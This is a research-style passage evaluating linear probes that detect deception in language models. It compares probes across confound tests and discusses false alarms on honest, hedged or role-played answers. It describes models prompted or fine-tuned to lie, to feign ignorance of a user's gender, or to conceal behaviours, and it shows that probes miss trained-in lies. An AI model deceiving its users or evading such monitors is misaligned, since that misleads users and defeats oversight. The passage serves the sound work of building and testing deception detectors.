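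The probes they tested differ mainly in their training data. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same training setup as *Representation Engineering* but fits a logistic regression instead of using PCA. Cundy and Gleave (2025) train their probe on truthful and false replies to identical prompts. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) ask the model whether it lied and probe its activations as it answers yes or no.

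The table gives AUROCs for Llama. A score near 0 means that the probe ranks false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Probe | Original conversations | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Representation Engineering* | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, same facts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Cundy and Gleave | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
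| Follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the likelihood test, the direction from *Representation Engineering* scored 0.588 on Llama, 0.870 on Gemma 3 and 0.302 on Gemma 4, so its dependence on likelihood varies a lot between models. Its compliance scores were much lower, at 0.069, 0.000 and 0.026, which means it nearly always rated a wrong answer in the requested brackets as more honest than a right answer in the other kind of brackets.

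The tests don't fully separate the confounds. In the likelihood game, a wrong answer also continues the pattern and earns a point, so a low score could come from pattern-following. In the compliance test, text with the wrong kind of bracket is probably also unlikely. But the follow-up probe and the probe trained on true and false facts scored perfectly on Llama's likelihood test and failed its compliance test, so likelihood can't explain every failure.

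Von Klinski and colleagues designed their own probe to avoid these problems. They trained it on true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, in positive and negated forms. They added yes-or-no questions with a system prompt instructing the model to answer incorrectly. The training data includes both answers to each question, labeled only by whether they are true. The false answer is both compliant and more likely, so the probe can't succeed by tracking compliance or likelihood.

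The new probe scored at least 0.988 on every confound test in all three models, and between 0.900 and 0.988 on the persona data. It differs from the probe trained on facts in chat format mainly in the extra questions and the chemical symbols. Leaving out the symbols made almost no difference, so the extra questions seem to be responsible for the new probe's scores.

The perfect scores on the confound tests are less impressive than the persona results, because the researchers built the training data to resist those confounds. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe passed all three confound tests but scored only 0.171 when both replies followed the same persona prompt.

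These tests leave confidence largely unexamined. The judge that filtered the persona replies had instructions to reject hedged answers, and the questions asked for a sentence that clearly implied yes or no. The researchers also kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly in all five samples. The persona data therefore contain almost no expressed uncertainty and little internal uncertainty, so a probe could score perfectly on every test and still label a hedged answer such as "Probably Bournemouth" a lie.

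### False alarms on truthful answers

Natarajan and colleagues describe a probe that labelled a truthful reply deceptive. Their system prompt told Gemma 2 9B to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. A customer then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. A probe trained with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' prompts flagged the model's truthful answer, but a probe trained on an instruction to tell outright lies did not.

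The first probe also failed across the MASK questions about facts that the model knew. Its AUROC was 0.374, so it usually gave an honest reply a higher deception score than a lie. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The compliance results above support this explanation, because a truthful spokesperson is also disobeying instructions. The best of the researchers' 16 more specific probes reached 0.697 on these questions, but they chose it after seeing the results.

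The probe also flagged many pieces of harmless fiction. Confidence need not explain either kind of false alarm, since a story or a plain "yes" can be free of doubt.

Some of the 16 instruction pairs involve confidence. In the bluffing pair, the honest instruction is to express uncertainty, and the dishonest one is to sound certain when unsure. In the evasion pair, the honest instruction is to answer directly, and the dishonest one is to deflect and equivocate. Firm wording could therefore score as deceptive on a direction from the bluffing pair, and vague wording could do so on a direction from the evasion pair.

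The correlation between the evasion and exaggeration probes' scores offers a rough check. The dishonest instruction for exaggeration is to make things sound more impressive than they are, which is nearly the opposite of being evasive. If both probes mainly tracked certainty, their scores should correlate negatively. But both belong to a group of probes whose scores correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. Certainty is therefore unlikely to dominate both, though both may respond to the model being told to misbehave.

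Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on 11 alternative sets of facts, one of which consisted of probabilistic and hedged statements. The choice of set explained only 2.5% of the variation in performance, while the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6%. This suggests that hedging in the training statements matters little when the same statement appears with both instructions, but it doesn't show how the probes score a hedged reply.

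### False alarms on unsure answers

A low overall false-alarm rate can hide a high rate on unsure answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their threshold so that it should flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, and honest but unsure replies are rare and score 1.5 standard deviations higher on average than the rest. The threshold would then be 2.33 standard deviations above the ordinary average, and it would flag about 20% of the unsure replies while the overall rate stayed close to 1%.

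The threshold also needs to be set carefully. When Cooney and colleagues repeated this work, they found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. With a threshold based on replies, the share of lies the probe caught in role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Cooney and colleagues then tested lie detectors on open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Their main dataset pairs honest and dishonest replies to trivia questions, but keeps only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. This filter makes a false answer more likely to be a lie, but it also removes most honest but unsure answers, so the results can't provide a false-alarm rate for them.

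Another of their datasets comes closer. They gave a model the user's gender and told it to use that information but deny having it. When someone asks about the user's gender, the model falsely says that it doesn't know, but it can give the same answer truthfully when asked about the user's age or hair colour.

On Qwen 3.5 27B with these instructions, the probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.68. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on honest and dishonest replies, was 0.50, which is chance level. The follow-up probe had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 and a balanced accuracy of 0.85.

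This is some of the best evidence that a probe can distinguish feigned ignorance from real ignorance without relying on how unsure the reply sounds. But the questions about gender also differ from the others in subject, and the system prompt tells the model to deny only one kind of knowledge. The probe could be detecting either difference.

They also trained 13 models to conceal a behaviour or belief and used the models' written reasoning to verify that they knew what they were hiding. Median balanced accuracy on these models was 0.52 for the Goldowsky-Dill method and 0.65 for the follow-up probe, compared with 0.85 and 0.81 on prompted lies. Good performance on prompted lies therefore transfers poorly to lies that come from training.

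Detectors that ask a model about its own honesty can also raise false alarms, because some models confess to things they haven't done. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that it didn't have, such as inventing citations. It falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of cases, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. A confession therefore doesn't prove that a model lied earlier.

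### Crossing honesty with confidence

None of these four papers varies honesty and confidence separately in one dataset and scores all the replies with one fixed probe. Such a test could use questions that the model answers correctly. Each question would have four prewritten replies, which state a true or a false claim in firm or hedged wording and follow the same neutral prompt. For a question about Australia's capital, "It's Canberra" and "I think it's Canberra" would differ only in confidence, and replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" would change only the claim.

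The researcher should fix the probe's direction, layer and threshold before testing. Training a new probe on the crossed data would instead test whether honesty and confidence can be separated at all. A new probe might learn to discount hedges even if the original was highly sensitive to them.

The averages below are invented, with higher scores meaning more honest.

| | Firm wording | Hedged wording |
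|---|---|---|
| True claim | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| False claim | 0.4 | −0.8 |

Changing a false claim to a true one raises the probe's score by 1.6, and changing hedged wording to firm wording raises it by 1.2. The probe responds to honesty, but it responds three quarters as strongly to firm wording.

A single AUROC could easily hide a probe's dependence on confidence. If scores within each cell are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the overall AUROC is 0.92, but the AUROC for hedged truths against firm lies is only 0.71. If 80% of the truths were firm and 80% of the lies hedged, the overall AUROC would rise to 0.98, making the problem even harder to notice. Researchers should therefore report the AUROC for each pair of cells.

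The same data could test whether projection works. If it does, removing a confidence direction should reduce the effect of wording from 1.2 to nearly zero and leave the effect of the claim near 1.6. If both effects shrink, the projection has also removed information about honesty. Comparing the result with that of removing random directions would show how much of any change is specific to confidence.

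Part of this test would take little extra work. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* already has prompts that combine honest and false answers with eight styles, and its method could be extended to two more, one certain and one doubtful. The test would still need prewritten replies to separate the claim from the instruction to lie.

The test would be more informative if it included questions the model is unsure about, like the Bournemouth one. A probe for strict honesty should score "Probably Bournemouth" above "Bournemouth, without question", but for Canberra it should score the firm wording higher. If firm wording raises the score on both questions, the probe is responding to how certain the answer sounds, regardless of how certain the model is.
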